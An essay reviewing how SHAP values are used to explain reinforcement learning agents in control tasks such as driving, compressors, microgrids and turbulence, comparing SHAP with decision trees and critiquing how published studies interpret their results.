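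After training, the researchers had the agent drive a new route and computed SHAP values for each state along it, using the same drive as background data. They used the drive instead of random inputs because random inputs could include combinations of values that never occurred in training.

They then drew what they call an RL-SHAP diagram. Each panel plots one feature against the distance travelled and colours the line by the feature's SHAP value at that point. Red means the feature pushes the agent towards accelerating, blue means it pushes towards braking, and grey means it has little effect. Unlike a bar chart of averages, the diagram shows a feature's value and its contribution together at each point.

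At 270 metres, for example, the car is travelling at 21.7 metres per second and the limit has just risen to 33.3. The agent accelerates as hard as it can. Its average action is 0.08. The current limit adds 1.45, the car's speed subtracts 0.78, the previous acceleration adds 0.09, and the other four features together add about 0.16, for a total of 1.

The researchers conclude that the agent accelerates mainly because of the high speed limit, which is surely right. But the −0.78 for speed is easy to misread, because it counts against accelerating even though the car is far below the limit. SHAP compares the speed with other speeds on the same drive, and the limit with other limits on the drive, but it never compares the speed with the limit. A driver would think about the gap between the two, which SHAP splits into two large contributions with opposite signs. The larger one is bigger than the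 whole distance from the average action to full acceleration.

The speed panel is red when the car is slow and blue when it is fast, and Liessner and colleagues infer that the agent tries to keep a particular average speed. But any agent that accelerates less at higher speeds would produce this pattern, because SHAP measures each speed against the background data. The switch from red to blue near the average comes largely from the method, so it isn't evidence that the agent is aiming for that speed.

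The panels for the second upcoming limit are mostly grey, and the researchers say this information seems less important to the agent. That conclusion doesn't follow for one of the two features, the distance to the second limit. The route never has two changes of limit within 150 metres, so this distance stays at 150 throughout. SHAP can only replace 150 with 150, so the feature's SHAP value has to be zero whether or not the agent would respond to other distances. A route with closely spaced limits would have tested whether it does.

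Other parts of the diagram fit the task well. The distance to a lower speed limit turns blue as the car approaches it. The previous acceleration pushes the agent to keep doing what it was doing, as expected from a reward that penalises abrupt changes. Liessner and colleagues say they would have been alarmed if high speed had made the agent accelerate more. They didn't find that, and they report no change to the agent.

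The diagram can show only one action, because a line can have only one colour at each point. Engelhardt and colleagues praise its use on this simple problem but consider it harder to use with several actions. An agent with five actions would need five copies of every panel.

### Drones and a robot arm

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) turns a drone's three continuous actions (horizontal speed, vertical speed and rate of turn) into a sentence. It compares each action with a reference action and puts it into one of three categories, such as slowing down, speeding up or keeping the same speed. The combined description might be that the drone slows down, keeps its altitude and turns right. It then uses SHAP values to give a written reason based on the drone's state, and a separate visual explanation covers the camera image.

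There are only 27 possible descriptions, so a person can understand one during flight. But the descriptions omit amounts, so a drone gets the same description whether it brakes gently or hard. For a policy with continuous actions, the amount is often what needs explaining.

A second drone study, *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applies DeepSHAP to an agent that flies by depth images, in order to detect attacks that alter the input to mislead the agent. A detector can use thousands of SHAP values, too many for a person to read. The detector works only if these values change during an attack, which is easier to test than whether they explain the agent correctly.

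In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) first trained the robot arm in a simulator. Rewards were so sparse that the agent needed hindsight experience replay, a way of learning from failed attempts. Remman and Lekkas then worked with Strümke to compare KernelSHAP with the causal version of SHAP. This comparison examined the explanation methods and did not try to improve the agent.

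### Compressed air for a factory

Factories use compressed air to drive tools, and making it takes a lot of electricity. Bezold and colleagues trained agents to control up to three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a toolmaker. Two can vary their speed, while the third is either off or running at a fixed speed. The agent observes the system's pressure, the current level of every compressor, and a forecast of demand for the next 5, 15 or 25 seconds in five-second steps. Its reward penalises energy costs, excess pressure and switching the fixed-speed compressor too often.

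The researchers trained the agent in simulation and tested it on demand recorded at the factory. On a representative day, the agent kept the pressure lower than the factory's own controller did and used about 4% less energy.

They explained the agent in three ways. The simplest was to hold the pressure fixed, raise the forecast demand step by step, and plot the agent's response. With one compressor the output rises smoothly, but with three it jumps at the points where the agent brings in another compressor. An engineer can read these thresholds from the curves. This method works well with so few features but would be impractical with the walker's 17.

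The second method measures gradients, or how much the action changes when one feature changes very slightly, and the third is SHAP. Both rank pressure first in every set-up, usually followed by the first forecast value. Bezold and colleagues call this agreement robust evidence that pressure and the forecast govern the policy.

The agreement between SHAP and the gradients is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two methods are closely related. For a linear policy, the gradient method scores a feature by the size of its weight, and the average absolute SHAP value is that size multiplied by the feature's average distance from its mean. The two methods can therefore rank the features of a linear policy differently only if some features vary more than others.

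This is probably why pressure stands out much more in the gradients than in the SHAP values, a difference the researchers report but don't explain. After rescaling, pressure ranges from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast can range from 0 to 1. If both are spread evenly, pressure typically differs from its average by 0.15 and the forecast by 0.25. A pressure gradient five times as large as the forecast's would then give a SHAP importance only three times as large.

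In the set-up with three compressors and three forecast values, SHAP ranks the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, but the gradients rank it below.

#### What the sum hides

Bezold and colleagues add up the actions before computing SHAP values, so each state has one set of values instead of three. These values can explain how much air the system produces in total, but not which compressor produces it.

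Suppose the agent raises compressor 1's setting by 0.3 and lowers compressor 2's by 0.3 because compressor 1 is already running. The total doesn't change, so compressor 1's level gets a SHAP value of zero for the total, even though it determined which machine does the work. Engelhardt and colleagues' method, which averages absolute values over the actions, would show this effect clearly.

The compressor levels get little credit in most set-ups. Bezold and colleagues suggest that the agent attends to pressure and demand first, or that the choice of compressor matters little for efficiency here. The summing may also be a reason, which they could test by explaining each compressor separately.

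The study's interpretation of its numbers has two smaller problems. In the simplest set-up, pressure has an average absolute SHAP value of 0.374, which the researchers take to mean that pressure increases the output by 0.374. But averaging absolute values removes the sign, and their own scatter plots for a larger set-up show that high pressure lowers the output. The network also contains an LSTM, which stores information from earlier steps. This memory isn't one of the features, so SHAP can't attribute any of the output to it.

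#### An agent after five rounds of training

For comparison, the researchers computed SHAP values for an agent that had barely begun to learn. The level of compressor 1 ranked as its most important feature, ahead of pressure. They conclude that explanations are informative only if the agent already performs reasonably well.

The opposite conclusion seems at least as reasonable. SHAP values can correctly describe a bad agent's policy, and an engineer who saw that pressure had little influence on a compressor controller's actions would have good reason to reject the controller. This is the closest either of the two recent energy studies comes to using SHAP to catch a faulty agent, although the researchers already knew this one was faulty.

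The chart would not be a reliable warning, however, because the fully trained agent in the same set-up also gives more weight to the level of compressor 1 than to the first forecast value. A researcher who called this noise in one agent and a complex interaction in the other would be relying on already knowing which agent is which. Bezold and colleagues do not report changing any agent as a result of SHAP.

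### A village microgrid in a cyclone

Nejati Amiri and Guéniat's agent has more features than any other in the table. It runs a simulated microgrid for a coastal village in India, with solar panels, wind turbines and a battery. Every hour it decides how much to charge or discharge the battery and how to divide the available power between essential, business and agricultural users. The reward weights unmet demand from these groups at 7, 2 and 1 respectively, and also favours long battery life.

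The 30 features are six measurements from each of the last five hours: the battery's charge, the three demands, the renewable generation, and the net energy, which is generation minus total demand. Two of the five actions are commands to charge and discharge. The other three are scores that a formula turns into shares of the available power.

With uncertain weather, the agent scored 0.9956 on an index of how well it met demand, where 1 is perfect. Model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem every hour using a forecast, scored 0.9989 but needed about 5,800 times as much computation per decision. The battery would last an estimated 15.9 years with the agent and 15.1 years with model predictive control.

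This study ran KernelSHAP on 5,000 states, once for each action and once for the agent's estimate of future reward. It presents the results as beeswarm plots, in which each dot is one state, positioned by SHAP value and coloured by feature value. The plots show the direction of each effect and stay readable because they include only the top ten features. Explaining each action separately also avoids the cancellation that affects the compressor study.

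Most of the results are unsurprising. An energy surplus or high renewable generation makes the agent charge the battery.

#### The same information several times

The other measurements from the same hour fully determine the net energy. Two controllers could therefore behave identically, one by reading the net energy and the other by subtracting the demands from the generation. KernelSHAP would attribute the first controller's output entirely to the net energy and spread the second's over four features. The pendulum's cosine and sine pose the same problem, which here recurs for each of the five hours. A plot that ranks net energy above generation may therefore reflect how the network happens to do the sum.

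The battery's charge history causes a similar problem. The battery holds 780 kilowatt-hours and its converter can pass 52 kilowatts, so the charge can change by at most about 7 percentage points per hour, ignoring losses. KernelSHAP can still create an input in which the battery is 90% full now and was 40% full an hour ago.

In the plot for the estimated future reward, a high charge now raises the estimate, while a high charge four hours ago lowers it. Nejati Amiri and Guéniat suggest that the old charge may reflect a battery that the agent has underused. A simpler explanation is that the network responds to the trend in charge. If the estimate were 3 × the current charge − the charge four hours ago, that would equal 2 × the current charge + the increase over four hours. Both a high charge and a rising charge would then raise the estimate, and the negative effect of the old charge would need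 no separate explanation.

They also describe this plot as showing what shapes the agent's decisions, but it explains the agent's estimate of its reward. A feature can affect that estimate without affecting behaviour, as the vertical coordinate did in the grid where the best move is always north.

#### Numbers that don't reach the grid

In the simulation, the agent cannot charge and discharge the battery at the same time, so its discharge command has no effect while the battery is charging. SHAP still explains the command in these states, and the plot for discharging includes them.

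The formula that turns the three scores for dividing power into shares depends only on the differences between the scores. If a drop in generation raised all three scores by 0.3, it would get a SHAP value of 0.3 in each of the three plots, even though no user's share would change. Computing SHAP values for the final shares instead would fix this.

#### A plot that could have led to a change

According to Nejati Amiri and Guéniat, agricultural demand isn't prominent in the plot for the agricultural share, probably because it has the lowest priority. This explanation fits the aims they gave the agent, but it fits their table of results less well. In the test with known weather, the agent left 31.6 kilowatt-hours of business demand unmet and only 1.2 of agricultural demand. Based on the village's average demand, that is about 1.7% of what businesses needed over nine days and 0.2% of what farms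 needed. By contrast, model predictive control met all the business demand and left 14 kilowatt-hours of agricultural demand unmet.

So the agent undersupplies the users it should favour. The SHAP plots contain a hint of this, since high business demand makes the agent discharge the battery less. The researchers suggest that the agent is saving energy for essential users, which is possible because those users lost nothing in that test, but this behaviour could also be a flaw left over from training. They could have investigated further by rerunning the bad hours with a different business demand, but they report no such test and no change to the agent.

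#### LIME as a check

To check the SHAP results, the researchers applied LIME to one hour in which the battery charged, one in which it discharged and one in which it did neither. They found strong agreement between the two methods. But Saulières notes that KernelSHAP is based on LIME. Both can therefore go wrong in the same way when the altered features make no physical sense.

The comparison is also loose because it sets a ranking from 5,000 states against three chosen hours. Differences between the two are hard to interpret because the paper's summary does not list current essential demand among the top SHAP features, although the feature is described as influential in its discussion of the charging plot.

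### Bidding in an electricity market

The *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial* for ASSUME, a software package that simulates electricity markets, shows how to set up a similar analysis for an agent that sells a power plant's electricity. The agent sets two prices, one for the minimum output that the plant can't avoid producing and one for the rest. It observes forecasts of demand and prices for the next 12 hours, prices for the last 12, and the plant's costs and previous output.

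In the example, a single 5,000-megawatt nuclear plant has enough market power to move prices, so some features depend on the agent's earlier bids, and the choice of states matters. The tutorial runs SHAP on observations saved during training, and the agent bids at random in the first 3 of up to 15 training episodes. The saved states therefore include prices that resulted from random bids and that the finished agent might never cause. Recording new episodes after training, as Liessner and colleagues did, would avoid this.

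### Explaining confidence and risk

Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) developed IxDRL, a framework that computes measures such as confidence and riskiness from records of an agent's episodes. According to Engelhardt and colleagues, the framework uses SHAP to show how each feature influences a measure overall and what explains a sudden change in that measure.

Like the return, such a measure has only one set of SHAP values, however many actions the agent has. A sudden jump in the measure also shows an engineer which steps of an episode to look at, which a SHAP chart of the actions does not.

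A drawback of IxDRL is that it requires a second model. According to Saulières, it computes its SHAP values with XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees into one prediction. The SHAP values describe how this model predicts a measure from the features, so they are only as good as its predictions. The model can also learn coincidental correlations. If a robot is at risk in the part of its stride where it happens to move fastest, the model may attribute the risk to speed, even if slowing down wouldn't make the robot safer.

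IxDRL uses SHAP to explain decision trees because there are too many of them to read, which makes it an odd example of using SHAP where trees fail.

### Dividing a reward among a team

Heuillet and colleagues (2022) changed the players to whole agents in a team and used the team's reward as the payout. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that this measures each agent's contribution but doesn't explain any agent's actions.

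Suppose robots A and B earn 10 points for lifting a box together but nothing alone, and robot C earns 4 points by collecting small items on its own. A and B each get a Shapley value of 5, and C gets 4.

As with features, someone has to define a player's absence. If an absent robot stands still, B may block the corridor that C needs, and C then earns its 4 points only when B is active. The values become 5 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. The team behaves as before and still earns 14 points, but half of C's credit has moved to B because of where B stands when it is switched off. Removing the absent robot from the simulation instead would give the first set of values.

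Teams usually have fewer members than an agent has features, which makes exact calculation easier. Three robots form only eight coalitions. The result can help a designer decide whether a fourth robot is worth having, or find a member that contributes nothing. To learn why, the designer would still have to examine that member's policy.

### Explaining a predictor and learning from it

Shapley values have also helped researchers understand the system a controller acts on. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (2025) applies them to a network that predicts tearing modes, a type of instability in the plasma of a fusion reactor. Controllers have to avoid this instability, but the network only predicts it, so the paper doesn't explain an agent.

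The analysis gives the largest role to the temperature of the electrons in the core and to how sharply the plasma's rotation peaks there. It also suggests that heating the plasma away from its centre could make it more stable. Operators can try this on a machine, so it is more useful than a plot that agrees with what they already knew. An experiment on the DIII-D reactor validated the framework.

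In studies of turbulence, SHAP values are used directly in the agent's reward. Air or water flowing along a wall causes friction, which an agent can reduce by disturbing the flow near the wall. *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning* (2025) uses SHAP to find the structures in the flow that matter most, and trains an agent to act on them. This reduced drag by 33.7%. An agent rewarded directly for lower drag achieved about 31.9% and needed twice as much power. After subtracting the power each agent used, the savings were 30.6% and about 25.9%. The SHAP-trained agent also did better than the alternatives in two other flows without retraining.

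*Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (Tonti and Vinuesa, 2026) compares three rewards based on SHAP values. The values come from U-nets, neural networks that take in one grid of values and output another. The first reward uses a U-net that predicts how the flow will move, and the second uses one that predicts friction at the wall. The third combines SHAP values from two U-nets, one for friction and one for changes in pressure at the wall. The combination worked best, reducing drag by 34.44% with only 0.43% in added power. Opposition control, a standard method that counteracts the motion of the fluid near the wall, reduced drag by about 23%.

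These are the clearest cases in which SHAP improved an agent, because the gain in performance was measured. Useless SHAP values would probably have made a poor reward. But the values explain the U-nets' predictions, dividing them among parts of the flow to show which parts matter for friction. Explaining why the trained agent acted as it did at a given moment would require a separate analysis of its policy.

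*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds SHAP into training more directly, using each feature's importance to guide the agent's updates. Versions with equal weights for all features, or without SHAP, were less robust. On Pendulum, the method achieved returns comparable to those of SAC, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, though SAC reached a good solution faster.

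None of this requires a person to read the SHAP values, which avoids the risk of being misled by a plausible story but also means that people learn nothing from them. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* and the ReShap method of Qian and colleagues instead use SHAP values to help build a simpler copy of the agent that a person can read.

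## Whether SHAP is the default, and whether the failure of trees is the reason

Engelhardt and colleagues claim that many researchers turn to SHAP and that they do so because decision trees fail. The first claim can be checked against surveys of the field, but the second is harder to check because it concerns researchers' motives.

### How common SHAP is

In the survey by Saulières, which covers work up to 2024, SHAP is much less common than decision trees and saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice.

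| Method | Works |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 32 |
| Decision trees | 27 |
| SHAP | 15 |
| Summaries made of example sequences | 13 |
| LIME | 3 |

The trees include 17 surrogates and 10 policies that are trees from the start, although 4 of those 10 were not designed for interpretability. The 15 SHAP works are about 6% of the 238 that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning. One of the 15 dates from 2019, two from 2020, four each from 2021 and 2022, three from 2023 and one from 2024, so SHAP shows no sign of taking over. But the survey draws mainly on earlier surveys and the papers they cite, which makes recent applications easy to miss. For example, its SHAP lists leave out Engelhardt and colleagues' 2024 paper.

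Saulières doesn't count continuous control separately. An older review comes closer because it sorts 59 papers by application. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, found no SHAP or LIME in the papers on video games, where saliency maps and trees were popular. The three groups of control papers look different:

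| Application | Papers | Using SHAP | Using trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| System control, such as traffic lights and power | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Robot arms and cranes | 6 | 3 | 0 |

SHAP is the most common method, used in 11 of the 29 papers. Two of the three papers that use trees also use SHAP. Control tasks don't always involve continuous actions. Three of the 11 SHAP studies used DQN, which needs a fixed list of actions, and the traffic-signal agent of Rizzo and colleagues also chose from a list.

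Only six of the 29 papers used DDPG, TD3 or SAC, which are designed for continuous actions. Five of the six used SHAP and the other used saliency maps. This is the best support in either survey for calling SHAP the default in continuous control, but six papers are very few, and two of them are about the same robot arm and lever. They also come from a short period. Hickling and colleagues preferred papers from the previous three years, and nearly half of those they chose appeared in 2021.

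SHAP is not the default for explaining reinforcement learning agents in general. It is a common choice for control agents with numerical observations, and may well be the usual choice when their actions are continuous.

### Did trees fail first?

Trees fail on some of these agents. On the half-cheetah and the walker, trees with 1,024 leaves lost about half of the agent's return, and a tree that size is too large for a person to read. Hickling and colleagues make the same connection as Engelhardt and colleagues. They found fewer trees in vehicle control than in video games and attributed this to vehicle-control agents being harder to mimic.

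Engelhardt's own work also fits the claim. The 2023 paper fitted trees to tasks with one action dimension, and the 2024 paper used SHAP on tasks with two or more. But the 2024 paper cites earlier literature for the failure of trees, and one group's move from trees to SHAP is little evidence of why other researchers chose it.

The other evidence gives less support to the idea that SHAP is used because trees fail. None of the seven papers on system control used a tree, but Hickling and colleagues describe this as a gap for future studies to explore, and don't say that anyone had tried trees there and failed. At least three of the four agents explained with SHAP in that group chose from a list of actions, so the difficulty of imitating continuous torques couldn't have prevented the use of trees for them. Dmitruka and Freivalds later fitted a tree with 100 leaves to a power-grid agent with 219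 possible actions.

A tree might also have worked in some of the best-known continuous cases. Liessner and colleagues' car has seven features and the smallest compressor set-up has three, and each has one action. Small trees have worked on some tasks of that size, but a plain tree kept only 5% of the agent's return on Inverted Double Pendulum, which also has one action. Still, with only one action, neither case can be an example of turning to SHAP because there were too many torques.

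Hickling and colleagues describe two studies that each tried SHAP, LIME and linear model trees on a single agent. Tree failure was not the reason for using SHAP in either study. In the master's thesis on path following, the tree performed well and gave an overview of the policy that SHAP did not, and the author thought that such trees might become the gold standard. More accurate trees were harder to read, however. In Løver and colleagues' study of ship docking, trees were better for real-time explanations because SHAP and LIME were too slow, but SHAP gave better explanations when speed didn't matter.

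Saulières finds that only 55 of the 238 works compare their explanations with those of another method. Some researchers may have tried a decision tree, given up and not mentioned it, but the published record can't show that this usually happened.

SHAP isn't the only option when a decision tree fails. Landajuela and colleagues search directly for short formulas that control an agent with continuous actions. Hickling and colleagues report that these formulas outperformed leading deep reinforcement learning methods across eight tasks. The search produces a new policy instead of explaining an existing one, but someone who needs a readable controller may prefer a formula to a chart of SHAP values.

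### Other reasons to choose SHAP

Researchers probably choose SHAP in large part because it is convenient. Saulières finds 13 works that use SHAP to explain single actions, and 10 of them use KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP, the two standard versions. A researcher with a trained agent and some recorded states can run either with existing software.

Copying the agent into a decision tree takes more work than using SHAP, because trees fitted to the same agent can perform very differently and a researcher may have to fit and test several. SHAP doesn't require training a copy, and the main choice is which background data to use.

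SHAP saves the researcher work but doesn't reduce computing time. It took hours on the larger robots, while a small decision tree for docking took minutes to build.

A second attraction of SHAP is that it doesn't change the agent's return. This is an advantage over replacing the agent with a tree, but a researcher can also leave the agent in control and use the tree only to explain it, as Gjærum and colleagues did with their ship. A low return for the tree then doesn't endanger the ship, though it suggests that the tree may not act like the agent.

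Researchers may also use SHAP out of habit. Saulières notes that they mainly use it to explain classifiers, and suspects that work on classifiers has shaped the whole field. The survey lists 176 works that explain policies and 90 that explain single actions, but only 13 that explain sequences of actions, which classifiers don't have. The influence of classifiers explains this neglect of sequences better than it explains a preference for SHAP over trees, because researchers also copy classifiers into trees.

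Hickling and colleagues point out that SHAP suits agents with numerical inputs and trained operators, whereas saliency maps need an image. This is a reason to prefer SHAP to saliency maps, but not to decision trees, which can use the same numerical inputs.

Neither survey asked researchers why they chose SHAP, so any ranking of these reasons is a guess. Convenience seems the most likely reason for agents with one action or a short list of them, since trees often work there. The failure of trees is a good reason to use SHAP for an agent that controls six torques, whether or not it was the researchers' reason.

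### SILVER

SHAP can also be a step towards a readable copy. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, argue that Shapley values alone don't let people reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour, because each set of values describes a single state. Their method, known as SILVER, uses the values to find where the agent switches between actions:

1. Run the agent, record its states and compute the Shapley values of all the features in each state.
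2. Sort these sets of values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find points that are about equally far from both centres.
4. Look up the recorded states that those points came from.
5. Fit a linear formula to these boundary states, and use its sign to choose the action.

For one agent that balances a pole on a cart, the formula is

score = −0.5 × position − 0.687 × speed − 1.09 × angle − rate of rotation − 0.018.

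The cart moves left if the score is positive and right otherwise. When the pole leans and falls to the right, the score is usually negative, so the cart moves right to get back under it. Li and colleagues made rules like this for three agents, and all three rules reached the maximum return in ten test episodes.

The second task, Mountain Car, is more puzzling. Two of the three rules earned more than the agents they came from. One of these is 0.35 × position − speed − 0.3, and the car accelerates left only if the result is positive. In Gymnasium's version of the task, the position lies between −1.2 and 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07 in either direction. The result is then always negative, so the car would always accelerate right, and its engine is too weak to climb the hill that way. The formula may be meant for rescaled features.

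It is also unclear how much the Shapley values contribute. In any state they add up to the action minus the average action, so states with different actions always have different totals, which is partly why the clusters separate the actions. A simpler method fits a formula directly to the recorded states and actions, and it did about as well when Qian and colleagues compared the two on the cart and pole.

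The number of boundaries in SILVER also grows quickly with the number of actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of actions, and a state can lie near several clusters at once. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* deals with this by labeling each boundary state with the action the agent would take there, then fitting a tree or a regression to those labels. The training set has only 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner.

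Li and colleagues tested only tasks with two actions and plan to handle continuous actions by dividing them into fixed values. With just three values per torque, the walker would have 729 combinations of torques and 265,356 pairs of those combinations.

### ReShap

ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, drops the boundary states. It records 1,000 episodes and fits a tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all the recorded states and actions. It also computes SHAP values for the agent, but these do not affect the three fitted models, so the method gives two separate explanations of the same agent.

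On the discrete Lunar Lander, the SHAP values and the decision tree complement each other. Vertical speed has the largest average SHAP value for all three agents that Qian and colleagues trained, and the tree for the PPO agent also splits first on vertical speed. If the lander is descending faster than 0.1 and its rate of rotation is at most 0.02, the tree fires the main engine. The tree therefore adds thresholds and actions to the SHAP chart's ranking of features.

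Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to a depth of three for legibility, but measured fidelity and return only on the full trees. The table shows each full tree's return on the lander as a share of its agent's return.

| Algorithm that trained the agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

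Linear regression fails because it treats the numbers that label the four engine commands as points on a scale. In the DQN row, the tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states, and logistic regression did so in only 73.0%. Yet the tree earned less than half of the agent's return and logistic regression nearly twice as much.

Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes more sense for choosing a replacement controller than for choosing an explanation. An engineer who read the logistic regression to find out why the agent lands badly could miss the mistakes that the regression left out. The tree isn't clearly a better guide, because it differs from the agent in 22% of states and adds mistakes of its own.

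The tree's low return may come partly from its training data. ReShap learns only from states the agent visited and, unlike DAgger, does not collect states where the copy goes wrong. Engelhardt and colleagues did collect such states, and they solved the discrete lander with an oblique tree of depth 2.

Trees did much better in the Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man they almost exactly matched the returns of the PPO and DQN agents, and in Road Runner they achieved 102.7% and 98.9% of those agents' respective returns. Road Runner has 18 actions, so having many actions doesn't by itself make a tree fail. The tree's task was made easier, though, by an image-processing network that supplied 16 features, so the tree only had to copy how the agent chose an action from them.

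The A2C agents took the same action at every step in both games, so copying them perfectly shows nothing. ReShap also doesn't test the claim about trees and continuous control, because all three tasks have discrete actions.

### Whether people can predict the agent

Whether an explanation is readable depends on the people reading it, but most researchers don't test their explanations on people. Saulières counts user studies in 55 of the 238 works. Hickling and colleagues found only a few among their 59 papers, and few of those had enough participants to support firm conclusions.

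Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action the tree would choose in each of four game states. They recorded the answers and response times, and asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5. They present the results as charts and conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

The task measures whether people can follow a tree, not whether they can predict the agent, which sometimes acts differently from the tree. No group worked from SHAP charts instead of a tree. The questions also don't match the tree printed in the paper. They give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but the path Qian and colleagues trace through the printed tree tests three other features, against thresholds of about 20 or less.

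The questions do match the tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which reports a similar study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. In the second question, feature 12 is about 6,893 (the tree's threshold is about 14,173), feature 4 is 765 (threshold about 2,305) and feature 2 is about 6,188 (threshold about 6,695). All three values are below their thresholds, so the answer is action 7. Someone could get this right without knowing what the features mean or having seen the game.

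Other studies compare different explanations or ask a different question. According to Hickling and colleagues, 83% of the participants in a study by Liu and colleagues preferred a tree to two ways of highlighting parts of an image. This preference doesn't show that the tree helped them predict anything. Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people without expert knowledge and found that they needed both saliency maps and a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards to understand how the agent worked. In a study of the game StarCraft 2 by Druce and colleagues, participants supplied their own motives for the agent's behavior, such as fear of certain enemies.

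None of these studies compares how well people predict an agent's actions from SHAP charts and from a tree. In such a test, anyone shown the SHAP values for a state could work out the agent's action by adding them to the average action, so participants would have to study charts for some states and then predict the agent's actions in others.

A small, accurate tree should do better on that test, since a reader can apply it directly to a new state, while someone with SHAP charts has to guess how the pattern continues. Li and colleagues make essentially this argument for turning Shapley values into rules. The outcome is much less clear for the half-cheetah, where a tree that kept nearly all of its agent's return had thousands of leaves. People might predict the robot's six torques badly from either explanation.
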